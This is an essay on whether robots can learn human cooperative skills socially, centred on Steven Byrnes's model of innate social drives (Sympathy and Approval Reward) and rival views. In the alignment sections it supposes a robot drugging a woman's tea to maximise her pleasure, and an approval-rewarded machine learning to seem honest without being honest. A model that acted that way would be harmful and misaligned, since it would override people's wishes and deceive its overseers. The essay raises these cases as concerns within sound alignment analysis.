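# Can robots learn through social interaction the cooperative skills that humans partly inherit?

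## What is claimed, and what it would mean to reproduce an inherited skill

Social learning in robotics is the study of how machines can pick up skills from people or other machines by watching them, copying them and responding to their approval or correction. Breazeal and Scassellati (2002), reviewing the field, wrote that it was of practical interest because ordinary owners could adapt a robot to their own homes without programming it, and the robot could keep gaining abilities without more work from its designers. Cooperation is harder to teach this way than stacking blocks. People learn to share, help and take turns partly from the families and playgroups they grow up in, but they also start with a body, wants and habits of attention that their genes helped to build, and a robot depends on its makers for its starting equipment.

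Suppose a one-year-old girl and a household robot spend the same year with the same family. At the table every evening, both hear "give your brother some", a few hundred times in all, and both see the brother's face when he gets some and when he doesn't. The girl is hungry, likes her brother's company on most days, and checks her father's face to see how she is doing. The robot has cameras and microphones, and how the dinners change it depends on a rule that its programmers chose. If the rule strengthens whatever leads to a cleared table, the robot may learn to remove the brother's plate before he has finished. If the rule strengthens correct predictions of what comes next, the robot will become good at predicting when the father is about to say "give your brother some". Without a rule for turning experience into change, the robot will learn nothing from the year.

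Two AI safety researchers debated this point online. In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Viteri imagined an AI with a loving mother, peers to play with and a society to join, and argued that its upbringing would matter more than its inborn structure. Steven Byrnes replied that a rock raised in a loving family just sits there. When Viteri answered that the essay was about AIs, not rocks, Byrnes described a chess program that wanders the house until it finds a board, then plays itself for ten years. This AI shares a child's home but learns only which chess positions are good. Byrnes added that most children play with other children because they want to, and that this desire comes from the child's brain. The examples leave open whether some other robot could have a childhood, but they show that "the same upbringing" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the learner.

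### The argument in premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Humans inherit part of what makes them able and willing to cooperate.
2. Robots lack this inheritance.
3. What a learner takes from a social setting depends on what it brings to the setting.
4. Social training alone will therefore make a robot cooperate as people do only if the training can also supply what the robot did not inherit.

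Raising robots among people is a sensible plan if they can learn through social interaction the cooperative skills that humans partly inherit. Otherwise, designers have to build in beforehand some of what humans inherit, or find a substitute for it.

"Able and willing" refers to both social skill and social motive. Social skill is the ability to do well with others, such as by reading their intentions or coordinating on a task. A social motive is a desire for others' welfare, company or approval. A person can have the skill without the motive, as a confidence trickster does.

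Genes matter to social life, but it is unclear which social wants they supply directly. *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem* (2024), a paper on giving trained networks built-in concepts, discusses the drive for social acceptance, which seems nearly universal in humans. This drive may be as innate as imprinting, the process by which a hatchling attaches itself to a parent. Or children may derive it from hunger, after noticing early on that certain social cues come before food. If hunger and a family that responds to it are enough to produce a wish for acceptance, a robot builder needs to install just a few things. The paper's experiment shows only that the imprinting-like route is possible in principle.

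### How genes influence social behaviour without storing it

Genes build things that make some lessons easy and others unlikely, rather than holding instructions for particular acts such as sharing food. The psychologist William McDougall came close to this idea in 1908, when he defined an instinct as an inherited disposition to notice and attend to certain objects, to feel a particular emotion on perceiving them, and to feel an impulse to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) reprints his definition. McDougall held that experience modifies both what triggers the instinct and what the creature then does.

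The body contributes to the social skills that humans inherit. Breazeal and Scassellati note in *Infant-like Social Interactions between a Robot and a Human Caretaker* that a one-month-old's poor eyesight (between 20/400 and 20/600) restricts visual attention to about two feet, roughly the distance to the mother's face when she holds the child. Poor eyesight therefore helps make faces central to what an infant sees before the infant knows anything about faces.

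An innate drive is a want or aversion that genes build into the nervous system and that steers later learning. Hunger is an obvious example, but some drives are social. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes how Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, that make isolation unpleasant and push the animal to seek company. Such a circuit needs no stored knowledge of any particular mouse; the animal can learn that.

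The same essay describes a 2012 computational model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that learns to detect the direction of gaze from simple built-in cues that guide attention. One crude cue detects when one object causes another to move, and the model labels the likely mover a "hand". A built-in face detector draws attention to the eyes. The model then works out the direction of gaze using the assumption that eyes tend to look towards hands. Following a caretaker's gaze helps a child attend to the same things as the caretaker, which supports imitation and theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person knows, wants or feels. The model shows that such a chain can work, but it doesn't establish whether infants follow it.

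Genes can also control the learning rate, meaning how much each experience changes the learner. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes gives the example of someone who is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears. Byrnes proposes that the brainstem first draws attention to the spider, and that the relevant learning happens only while the person is paying attention to what they can see. If the brain instead linked its alarm to whatever the person was thinking about, they would learn to fear Taylor Swift. Innate detectors for human faces and voices would let the brain steer social learning in a similar way. Byrnes is more confident in the detectors than in the attention mechanism, which is a newer idea.

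Inheritance can also affect when an animal learns. William James held in 1890 that most instincts exist to start habits and fade once they have done so. The timing of learning is better documented in songbirds. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times while its brain signals each error. When it sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals, and its performance stops changing. A robot with sharp vision, no need for company and a constant learning rate lacks these inherited influences on learning, even if it is raised in the same nursery as a child.

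### Innate and heritable

"Innate" is a troublesome word. Every trait needs both genes and an environment, and some philosophers would drop the term altogether. A workable sense is that people reliably develop an innate trait across the normal range of environments without having to learn it. Heritability is something else: the share of the differences between people in one population that goes with genetic differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* gives the basic formula as

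heritability = V_G / V_P

where V_P is the total variance of the trait in the population and V_G is the part due to genetic variation.

A trait can be strongly innate and still have a heritability close to zero. Block (1996) gives the example of the number of fingers on a hand in *How Heritability Misleads about Race*. Genes give almost everyone five fingers in any normal environment, and people with a different number mostly owe it to accidents or to problems in the womb, such as the damage caused by the drug thalidomide. V_G is therefore tiny compared with V_P. A trait can also be highly heritable without being innate. When only women wore earrings, wearing them was highly heritable because the difference between wearers and non-wearers followed a difference in chromosomes, even though no gene codes for earrings. Block also imagines a million clones of the politician Newt Gingrich raised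 in very different homes. The heritability of IQ among them would be zero because they would have no genetic variation.

Twin studies estimate heritability by comparing identical with fraternal twins. They help explain why some children are more cooperative than others, but not what nearly all children have in common, which a robot may lack. If every child had the same inborn desire for company, its heritability would be zero, but a robot without that desire would still lack something humans inherit.

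### How a machine learns, and in which loop

A reward function is the rule that scores what happens to a learning agent and so determines which behaviour is strengthened. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error to get higher scores under that rule. Evolution ultimately selects for survival and offspring, but those outcomes come too late for an animal to learn from. Asterisk's essay describes animals learning from intermediate rewards instead, from food and warmth to play and exploration.

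Imitation learning means learning to produce the behaviour found in recorded or observed examples. It needs no reward for the outcome, so a learner can copy a behaviour without having the internal state that leads people to do it. Byrnes pointed out to Viteri that a model which learns only by predicting what people say next will produce "I'm hungry" where a person would probably say it, not because the model is hungry. If the model were given an internal hunger signal, it would learn to ignore it, because the signal wouldn't help it predict what other people say. Viteri had in mind a less passive kind of training, in which the model also acts and then learns from what it observes.

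Both kinds of learning can take place in the inner loop, which is learning within one agent's lifetime. The outer loop is the slower process that changes what each new agent starts with. In humans that process is evolution, and in robots it is usually engineers testing a design, altering it and starting again. Joanna Bryson's *The Role and Nature of Learning for an Artifact* defines learning broadly enough to cover both loops, including hardware design, and compares this with saying that evolution "learned" to give birds of prey hooked beaks. It is safer to distinguish the loops, because a robot might never acquire a social drive from its own upbringing even though its makers use what they learned from that upbringing to build one into the next model.

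### Three meanings of "reproduce"

Breazeal and Scassellati stress that very different mechanisms can produce the same visible behaviour. An animatronic figure in an amusement park replays a human actor's movements very accurately but responds to nothing around it. In one sense it has plainly reproduced what the actor did, because its movements match, and claims about social robots often rely on that sense.

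Reproducing the *behaviour* means the robot passes the plate and waits its turn, which an observer can check by watching. Reproducing the *motive* means the robot passes the plate for the sort of reason a child might have, such as wanting the brother's welfare or approval. Watching one dinner can't show this, so someone has to change what the robot gains from sharing and see whether it still shares. *Holding up in new situations* means the robot keeps cooperating when food is short, a stranger joins the table or nobody is there to correct it. Testing this requires putting the robot in circumstances its training did not include.

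Success on one count is weak evidence for the others. Breazeal and Scassellati describe a robot that watches someone paint a wall and copies the path of the arm, though it may touch a brush or the wall only by chance. It reproduces the movement without the aim, so it would fail if the wall were moved. Children of 18 months can respond to the action a person intends as well as to the movements. Good motives don't guarantee success in new situations either, since a well-meaning person can misjudge them. And a robot with motives quite unlike a human's might behave well in many settings if its training covered enough of them.

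### From Turing's child machine to Kismet

The idea of raising a machine like a child is nearly as old as the computer. Turing (1950) estimated that sixty people might program an adult mind by hand in fifty years if none of their work had to be thrown away. As a quicker method, he suggested programming a child's mind and educating it. He supposed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

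In the plan's outer loop, an experimenter would change the child machine and keep the changes that worked. Turing compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in it to mutation, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. This should be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can think of a change to correct it. In the inner loop, reward signals would make the events just before them more likely to recur, and punishment signals would make them less likely. Turing recognized that these signals carry too little information to teach the machine everything. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would be hit a great many times. The machine would therefore also need "unemotional" channels such as language. Turing was less concerned that it might lack legs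 or eyes, given what Helen Keller had achieved, but expected other children to make excessive fun of it at school. Turing did teach one such machine a few things, but the teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

If the notebook picture is right, a robot loses little by inheriting nothing. The builders of social robots in the 1990s started from a different picture. In *Alternative Essences of Intelligence*, Brooks, Breazeal and colleagues (1998) traced human intelligence to development, social interaction, having a body, and the integration of the senses. At MIT they built Cog, a humanoid from the waist up with 21 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move). They wanted it to acquire social abilities in roughly the order that infants do, beginning with eye contact. By 1998 their system could detect faces, turn its gaze to them, find the eyes and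 copy a person's nods and head-shakes. They also gave Cog biases of attention, so it favoured skin tones when "lonely" and bright colours when "bored".

Cog could turn a crank or play with a Slinky but had little social ability, and Time's *The Machine Nurturer* reports that this gave Cynthia Breazeal the idea for Kismet. Kismet was a robotic head with movable eyebrows, ears, eyelids and mouth. It had three drives, which Time lists as social, stimulation and fatigue, each with an acceptable middle range. Without stimulation, a drive climbed out of its range, and Kismet's expression changed to prompt the person in front of it to engage more. Too much stimulation pushed the drive the other way, and the expression changed to prompt the person to ease off.

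Breazeal and Scassellati based this arrangement on infancy. A very young baby doesn't know what its cries mean to its mother, but she treats them as meaningful and responds consistently, so the baby learns which cries bring which response. Kismet was meant to learn in the same way how its expressions affected people, which would help it satisfy its drives. But Discover (1998) reported that Kismet "isn't really learning yet", and when Breazeal spoke to MIT News as a postdoctoral researcher, she still described a machine that learns through social interaction as the goal. Kismet's builders also wrote its social drive in by hand before any training began, so it is poor evidence that social training can supply a missing inheritance.

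### Five views

People now give five answers to the question. Byrnes, as summarised in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), argues that designers should work out how human social drives operate, edit them and install them in the machine before training starts. Viteri argues that for a sufficiently capable AI, the training data and procedure matter more than the inborn structure, and that programmers need to intervene only lightly. Supporters of a third view, whose best-known proposal is AI-Kindergarten, hold that social training can shape the inborn layer itself, so that later machines start out better prepared. A fourth view is that a model can learn the skills from text and video that people have already produced, without anyone raising it. The fifth is that a machine will have real concerns, for itself or for others, only if it has a vulnerable body to maintain.

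## The view that social drives must be designed in before training starts

Byrnes, who works at the Astera Institute, argues that most of the brain learns from experience, but that a small part, specified by genes, determines which experiences count as good or bad. If this is right, a family can teach a robot a great deal about people, but the robot won't care how those people feel unless somebody has first written that concern into its reward function. Byrnes is writing about future machines whose learning algorithms resemble the brain's. He assumes that their code will have a slot for a reward function and that programmers can put anything they like in it.

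### The Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. It starts with random settings, so its early output is useless to the animal, and it improves by learning during the animal's lifetime. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify its circuits, which trigger reactions directly and send the rewards and error signals that train the Learning Subsystem. For example, one group of neurons in the hypothalamus seems to respond to undernourishment by producing hunger, rewarding the cortex for finding food and slowing the body's growth.

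On this account, a squirrel's cortex and a human's run broadly similar learning algorithms. Squirrels get good at burying nuts and humans at making friends largely because their Steering Subsystems reward different things. The Asterisk essay *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses this view and argues that the same holds for AI, where a learning machine can learn almost anything and the steering part determines what it has to learn.

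Byrnes argues that even a very intelligent machine would not work out for itself that it ought to be kind, because kindness depends on existing wants that general intelligence doesn't supply. He imagines someone insisting that you put pebbles in your ears because your ears have no pebbles in them. You would keep asking why until the answers reached something you already wanted. He has also known a couple of high-functioning sociopaths well, who could make elaborate plans and explain correctly what honour or justice required, but weren't moved by it. This second piece of evidence is anecdotal, and it shows only that intelligence can exist without ordinary social drives, not that those drives are innate in everyone else.

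Byrnes gives several reasons for this in an earlier essay, *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025). Children crave admiration from a very young age, often when it gets them nothing. Adults do too. Byrnes says he would be more pleased to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thought highly of him than that an obscure bureaucrat did, even if the bureaucrat could do more for his career. The craving seems to exist in every culture, and its strength varies a lot between people, as sensitivity to pain does. None of this is conclusive. For example, a learned taste can also persist after it stops being useful, as when a retired trader still checks share prices every morning.

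### How can a fixed circuit react to an insult?

Suppose Rita makes a remark about politics that implies her friend Sam is stupid, and Sam feels stung. His understanding of the remark is a pattern of activity in his cortex, formed from concepts of Rita, politics and sarcasm that he has learned. In Byrnes's account, the sting comes from a circuit that Sam's genes built before he had learned any of those concepts.

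Genes can't wire the circuit to the right neurons in advance, because the neurons that come to represent an insult depend on what Sam learns. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes compares a person's learned knowledge to a vast set of unlabelled entries such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". Wiring the circuit to a whole region of cortex wouldn't work either, because hearing that Xiu thinks you're cute may feel very different from hearing it about Fang, even though both involve the same kinds of data. For the brain to learn the connection, something would have to produce a signal that marks the right answers. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. The learned concepts are the symbols, and the Steering Subsystem needs some way to identify what they stand for.

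Imprinting offers a simpler version of the problem. A gosling imprints between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, usually on its mother. Byrnes suggests that a crude detector in the gosling's brain responds to anything roughly mother-like, including a boot or a box. While the detector is active, it trains a second component to recognise exactly what the gosling is looking at. This training stops permanently 16 hours after hatching. The second component now recognises one particular goose, and because genes determine where its output goes, a fixed circuit can use that output to reward the gosling for staying close. Byrnes hasn't read the imprinting literature closely enough to know whether real goslings work this way, but the sketch shows how a fixed circuit can come to respond to something learned.

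### Byrnes's proposed solution

Byrnes's proposal for human feelings is more elaborate. He rewrote much of it for the May 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, dropping the example of the spider and the Taylor Swift daydream, which he thought he had described badly. The revised proposal has four ingredients.

The first is a set of crude detectors in the Steering Subsystem. A mouse's brainstem, for instance, responds to a dark shape expanding overhead, which often means a bird, and makes the mouse run. The set also includes the human face and voice detectors, and Byrnes thinks nearly all animals have detectors for their own species. When one of them fires, it triggers what he calls the social attention reflex, a brief, involuntary shift of attention towards the other person.

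A short-term predictor takes in activity from the cortex, predicts what a particular Steering Subsystem signal is about to do, and adjusts itself when the prediction is wrong. After spiders have frightened a person a few times, the predictor links the learned concept "spider" to alarm, so the person can feel alarmed just from hearing that there is a spider behind them. In the same way, the social attention reflex can fire when Sam is only thinking about somebody.

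The third ingredient is a predictor that Byrnes calls an interoceptive concept finder. It learns from interoception, the sense of what is going on inside one's own body. When Sam is keyed up, his Steering Subsystem registers the arousal, and an unlabelled pattern in his cortex represents the feeling. The concept finder learns to link the two, but it should do so only while Sam is attending to his own body. If he is reading a novel whose hero is in a rage, the pattern for rage is active although Sam is at most mildly annoyed, and learning from that moment would make the link less accurate. Byrnes therefore proposes that the learning rate falls to zero at such times, while the concept finder keeps producing output.

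If Zoe walks in looking tense, the social attention reflex draws Sam's attention to her and, for a fraction of a second, away from his own body. Without input from his body, the feeling concepts in his cortex settle on whatever best fits the sight of a tense Zoe, and the concept finder responds much as it would if Sam were tense himself. The fourth ingredient is a gate that opens only while the reflex is active, so the signal passing through it carries information about how somebody else seems to feel, and the circuit behind it can use that signal without a concept of Zoe.

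Sam's cortex works out what Rita meant and that she is displeased with him. Because she is talking to him, the reflex is active and the gate is open, so the circuit receives a signal of another person's displeasure and needs no concept of an insult. Byrnes predicts from this that social instincts can react directly only to what other people seem to feel, not to what they see or think. If Sam imagines that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, his Steering Subsystem cannot use the information, because it has circuits for arousal, pain and body temperature but none for saxophones.

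### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

Once the Steering Subsystem has a signal for another person's pleasure or displeasure, it can turn the signal into a reward. Byrnes proposes a "compassion / spite circuit" that combines this signal with two others. One records whether the other person counts as a friend or an enemy. The other is a brief surge of arousal that reflects how much is at stake, so that Sam reacts more strongly to his boss's mood than to his neighbour's even if he likes them equally. Roughly, and leaving out a good deal of Byrnes's detail,

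reward = (friend or enemy) × (stakes) × (how pleased the other person seems)

where the first term is positive for friends and negative for enemies. A friend's pleasure is then rewarding and a friend's pain unpleasant. For an enemy the signs flip, which gives spite and schadenfreude. This would also explain why an insult delivered with a grin can hurt, because if Sam has come to see Rita as an enemy, her enjoyment is unpleasant to him. Many things could make someone count as a friend, including bringing food when one is hungry.

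In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes uses the name Sympathy Reward for the part that makes people want their friends to be happy and not to suffer. The same circuit produces Approval Reward when the other person is thinking about you. In another essay, *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he writes that Approval Reward has its strongest effect when two people are paying attention to each other. When Zoe makes eye contact with Sam or says "hey", his social attention reflex fires strongly, and she is probably thinking about him. If she seems pleased, she is probably pleased with him. After thousands of such moments, Sam wants Zoe to be happy and also to like him.

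According to Byrnes, Approval Reward makes people want credit for helping, dread blame for doing harm, and follow the norms of those they admire. Because the predictors generalise, people can also feel the reward when they are alone, by imagining how someone they admire would react. Byrnes thinks pride and self-image come from this, and he notes that people can even care how a cartoon character would judge them.

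### An illustration with numbers

This example is an illustration, not Byrnes's formula. A household robot has to carry laundry to a bedroom. The direct route takes 20 seconds and passes close behind a woman who is reading. The route through the kitchen takes 35 seconds and keeps the robot in her view. The robot's task score is 10 points minus 0.1 for each second. Being startled counts as −5 on a scale of how the woman feels. The robot multiplies her expected feeling by a sympathy weight, *w*, and adds the result to its task score.

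| | Direct route | Kitchen route |
|---|---|---|
| Task score | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| Chance of startling her | 60% | 5% |
| Her expected feeling | −3.0 | −0.25 |
| Total if *w* = 0 | **8.0** | 6.5 |
| Total if *w* = 0.5 | **6.5** | 6.375 |
| Total if *w* = 1 | 5.0 | **6.25** |

The robot takes the direct route when there is no sympathy term, and still does when the term's weight, *w*, is 0.5. It switches to the kitchen only when *w* is above about 0.55. A sympathy term can therefore be present without changing what the robot does. If *w* were −1, as it might be for an enemy, the direct route would score 11 against 6.75 for the kitchen, and the robot would have an extra reason to startle her.

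A year in the household could make the robot's estimate of 60% very accurate, but it would not change *w*, which is Byrnes's point about social training. The woman could shout at the robot whenever it startled her, and it might then learn to go through the kitchen. But shouting would teach it this only if the programmers had made shouting lower its score, and they would then already have given it a crude version of Approval Reward.

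### Why sympathy alone would go wrong

Suppose the same robot could also spend an extra minute slipping a sedative into the woman's tea, after which nothing would startle her and she would feel blissful, at +10. The job would then take 80 seconds, so the task score would drop to 2. With *w* = 1, the total would be 12, almost double the score for the kitchen route. The scoring doesn't treat drugging her as wrong, because the sympathy term counts only how she feels and ignores what she would have agreed to.

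Byrnes expects something similar, on a far larger scale, from a powerful machine with Sympathy Reward and nothing to balance it. It might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, or replace humanity with whatever matter feels the most pleasure. In people, he argues, Approval Reward counteracts this, because someone who wants to be well thought of and takes pride in being decent has reason to respect other people's wishes, even when overriding those wishes would make those people happier. He finds the effects of Approval Reward harder to predict than those of sympathy, and the effects of the two together harder still. He also worries that kindness based on approval might not survive in a machine much more powerful than the people around it.

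Rewarding a robot with approval is also a problem at ordinary levels of power. A robot rewarded by Hugh's approval may learn to seem honest, because that is what Hugh rewards, and Byrnes thinks seeming honest is easier to learn than honesty. Byrnes is more hopeful about starting from a non-social want. A person who enjoys wine for its own sake tends to admire other people who love wine, and then takes pride in being a connoisseur. Likewise, a machine that disliked being confused might come to take pride in getting things right and in sharing what it had worked out. Byrnes calls his idea "convoluted" and is still unsure about parts of the mechanism.

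### Zador on wiring present at birth

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, reaches a similar conclusion from animal behaviour. Nautilus' *Why AI Needs a Genome* (2021), an article supported by the laboratory, presents his point that most animals manage very well with little learning. Bees don't have to learn to pollinate, and flies don't have to learn to dodge a swatter. Humans learn for far longer, but Zador thinks that even their ability to pick up language depends heavily on circuits that are ready for it. He compares the genome to a study guide that condenses a long book, and he wants to give AI systems something equally compact that produces useful behaviour. In a small test, Nikhil Bhattasali, a student in his laboratory, gave a program about two dozen artificial neurons connected as they are in the worm *C. elegans*. The program took much less time to learn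 to swim with this wiring than without it.

Zador's argument supports Byrnes only in part. Swimming is very different from sharing toys, and Zador and Byrnes differ on what is inherited. Byrnes leaves the cortex to learn from scratch and places the inheritance mainly in drives and reactions, while Zador thinks inherited wiring also supplies skills. If that holds for social life, a robot would need built-in social abilities as well as a sympathy term. But the article's examples of what AI can't do are out of date. One is output from GPT-3, an early language model, describing cranberry juice with a spoonful of grape juice as deadly. Later models have overcome such mistakes without anything like a genome. That progress weakens the case for building in skills but hardly affects the case for building in motives, because a very capable system can still lack any concern for others.

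### Was human kindness an accident?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think human kindness came about through a series of evolutionary accidents. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they start from the fact that people wince when someone else drops a rock on their own toe. They guess that our ancestors needed to predict allies and rivals, and that the easiest way for this ability to evolve was for each brain to use itself as a model of the others. The brain did not fully separate pretending to be someone else from feeling things oneself, so people who imagined another's pain felt some of it.

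They argue that an AI has no such shortcut because it doesn't start with a brain like the ones around it. It has no toe to stub and no nervous system that signals pain, so it has to learn about people as something unlike itself. It may learn to predict them extremely well by other means, much as a robot arm works well without blood, but predicting their pain wouldn't make it wince.

They also reject the idea of raising an AI like a child. Culture did shape human values, and they credit Christian belief in the equality of souls with a real part in ending slavery. But culture had those effects because of how human brains are built, and a different species would have responded differently to the same events. Even among humans, whose brains are built mostly alike, the results vary widely, which should worry an engineer who needs the same outcome every time.

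Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the story about the wince is a guess, and they expect the real history to be more complicated. Their general point, that the effect of an upbringing depends on the learner's starting point, is stronger than the story. But it doesn't show that kindness has only one possible origin, or that a robot needs human kindness to behave well. According to *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, an AI's motives can be quite unlike a person's, provided that they lead to safe behaviour in every situation the AI actually meets where it could do serious harm. A robot could meet that standard without wanting anyone's company or approval.

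### How strong is the evidence for the circuit?

Byrnes calls the division into two subsystems "rock-solid" and feels good about the attention mechanism, but he describes the compassion circuit as speculative and "oversimplified at best". He can only guess where in the hypothalamus or brainstem its parts might be. As one experiment, he suggests finding the brain's innate face detector, tracing where its signals go, and studying each target as a candidate for the social attention reflex. He also hopes that complete wiring diagrams of mouse and eventually human brains will help.

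Byrnes cites two rat experiments that fit the circuit. In one, from 2014, rats freed other rats from restraints only when they were on friendly terms. In the other, from 2015, rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat. He concedes that a simpler mechanism could explain both. Perhaps rats squeak in a particular way when they are happy, and other rats find the squeak rewarding. A robot designer could copy that mechanism much more easily, but a robot that found happy voices rewarding might be content with a recording of one.

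Byrnes also uses the circuit to make predictions about people. Someone who barely notices a stranger across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact should end up caring more about approval than about others' welfare. He suggests that many autistic people may show the reverse, because they notice people readily but find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it. He also expects extraverts and thrill-seekers to lean towards status over compassion, though he hasn't checked this and doesn't put much weight on it.

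Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, argues in a 2023 essay that empathy arises by itself once a brain learns to predict its own rewards. Watching someone else get hurt resembles getting hurt, so the brain gives the two situations similar values. Byrnes, who quotes the essay in *Against empathy-by-default*, replies that the situations aren't very similar, and that brains easily attach different feelings to things that have something in common, such as tofu and feta. He agrees that "his stomach is getting punched" overlaps with "my stomach is getting punched", and that the overlap produces a faint echo of the feeling. They disagree about whether the echo lasts. In Byrnes's view, ordinary learning should teach Sam's brain to tell the two apart, because his own stomach is fine each time he sees someone else take a punch. Byrnes's proposed mechanism protects the echo by dropping the learning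 rate to zero at just these moments. If Millidge is right, a machine with feelings of its own might come to share other people's without any extra design, but Byrnes's argument implies that it would soon learn not to.

*Rethinking Norm Psychology*, by the Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes, disputes the standard theory that humans inherit mechanisms specialised for handling social rules, and offers an explanation based on cultural evolution. Byrnes's circuit contains no rules, so some of her criticism doesn't apply to it, but he does use it to explain why people follow and enforce rules. A commenter on his *Social drives 2* objects that Approval Reward can keep a norm going once people already enforce it, but can't explain how the norm started, especially when it is harmless, as with fashion. A reply in the thread suggests that such patterns first arise for non-social reasons and become social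 afterwards. If so, part of human cooperation depends on a history that isn't in the reward function.

The biggest gap for a robot builder is that nobody has written a reward function that reliably produces kindness. Byrnes calls this an unsolved problem. He says a detailed model of human emotions would help, but that none exists and he doesn't know how to get one soon. He therefore makes a much stronger case that training needs the right drives than that anyone knows how to supply them.

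### Which beings would the drive attach to?

A sympathy term also needs a way to determine whose feelings count, which Byrnes calls the problem of the "moral circle". A machine may care as little about people as most people care about bacteria if the circle is too small, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears if it is too large. In the laundry example, a robot whose person detector responds only to faces might give the woman's feelings no weight when it sees her from behind, and so take the direct route even though *w* = 1.

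The detectors in humans are rough too. They reliably pick out family members and ignore bacteria, but people differ over whether to care about flies. Byrnes speculates that before a cultural change around 1300–800 BC, people in the Near East responded to realistic statues as if the statues were alive, which might be why they dressed and fed them.

The circle of concern can also change after the drive is in place. Someone who has always thought of bees as little machines may start to care about them after reading a blog post or because their friends do. It can shrink because sharing another person's pain is unpleasant and looking away brings relief. Byrnes gives the example of someone who stops seeing a friend called Ahmed because he is always miserable. A robot with Sympathy Reward might learn to avoid the sad member of the household for the same reason. Byrnes would tune a machine's detectors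 to people and leave out animals, because he reasons that most people want animals treated well when it requires no sacrifice from them. The robot's concern for a dog would then depend on how much its owner cared about the dog.

### Adapting the drives instead of copying them

A faithful copy of human social drives would include some that are undesirable in a household robot. Byrnes's list includes teenage angst, bloodlust and status-seeking. His circuit also produces unpleasant counterparts to sympathy and approval. Schadenfreude Reward makes an enemy's suffering enjoyable, and Provocation Reward makes people want to pick fights. He also suspects that people have a separate drive to feel feared, which would lead them to seek dominance for its own sake.

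Byrnes replies that designers should adapt the drives rather than copy them. The simplest change is to fix the friend-or-enemy setting at positive, which removes both unpleasant rewards. A machine without spite could still stand up to a bully, since sympathy for the victim and some planning would be enough. But a concept finder learns about feelings by having them, so a machine that has never felt spite may fail to recognise it in a person. He allows that designers might have to include a little spite, perhaps only during training, or find another way for the machine to learn what it is.

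In one approach, the machine would learn what pain is in others without feeling pain itself, which bears on the objection from Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI has no toes to stub. The machine could watch a lot of video of people and form its own concepts of their emotions, and programmers could then search inside it for those concepts and label them by hand. Byrnes currently leans towards this method over giving the machine human-like emotions, though he sees unsolved problems with keeping the labels accurate as the machine keeps learning. Even well-chosen drives may turn out differently in a machine, because in humans they have always operated in a human body, within a human culture and at human speed.

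A machine with built-in social drives would still need social training. Byrnes thinks it could develop sympathy by watching videos, but not the effects of Approval Reward, because nobody in a video is reacting to the machine. For those it needs live people, and he suggests plain conversation, in which someone gives it a problem and says "great!" when it succeeds. He thus concedes a large role to upbringing, though a smaller one than Viteri had wanted. Unlike parents, who Byrnes notes can't control whom their teenagers admire, designers would also choose whose approval counted, using software that recognises particular people.

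## The view that upbringing matters more than inborn structure

In Byrnes's account, somebody designs the machine's drives first, and upbringing then completes its development. Viteri argues that for a sufficiently capable AI, nurture matters more than nature. He defines nature as transistors, the transformer (the network design behind most language models) and gradient descent, which adjusts a network in small steps to reduce its errors. He defines nurture as the training data and the training procedure. Byrnes treats the reward function as the crucial piece of nature, but on Viteri's definition it could count as part of the training procedure, so some of their disagreement is about labels.

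Viteri wants AI researchers to think of themselves as parents, work out which ways of raising people make them kind and wise, and adapt those methods to transformers. He relies on the "bitter lesson", the claim that systems that learn from scratch with a lot of computing power eventually beat systems full of hand-written knowledge. If that also holds for values, there is little point in hand-coding kindness.

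### Why capable minds might turn out alike

Viteri thinks an AI given a child's upbringing need not turn out alien, despite the many differences between the two. His reason is that few designs for a mind work well, so minds that work well will tend to resemble one another. The most competent AI systems he knew of had nearly the same architecture, and accurate image-recognition networks tend to form the same internal concepts, such as detectors for curves. He does find even large language models strange when they have learned only to predict text.

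He then extends this from concepts to values. A machine that wants paperclips needs a concept of a paperclip, and he sees no reason why the pressure that makes concepts similar shouldn't also make the values built from them similar. But experience corrects factual mistakes in a way that it doesn't correct values. A poacher and a game warden may share an excellent concept of an elephant, and if either is wrong about where elephants drink, they will find none there and learn from the mistake, but nothing similar corrects the poacher's wish to shoot one.

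The argument therefore depends on cooperation, which Viteri illustrates with octopuses. He expects that if they had invented the transformer instead of people, they would by then have had reasonably human values, even though they belong to a distant branch of evolution. They would have needed computers, chip factories, global supply lines and a way to settle prices. All of this takes large-scale cooperation, which gets harder as groups grow. An octopus dealing with an exact copy of itself knows that the copy will do whatever it does, but it has much less reason to trust a crowd in which one cheat can ruin things for everyone. Viteri sees human progress as learning to cooperate in larger and larger groups, and notes that moral progress similarly looks like a widening circle of concern.

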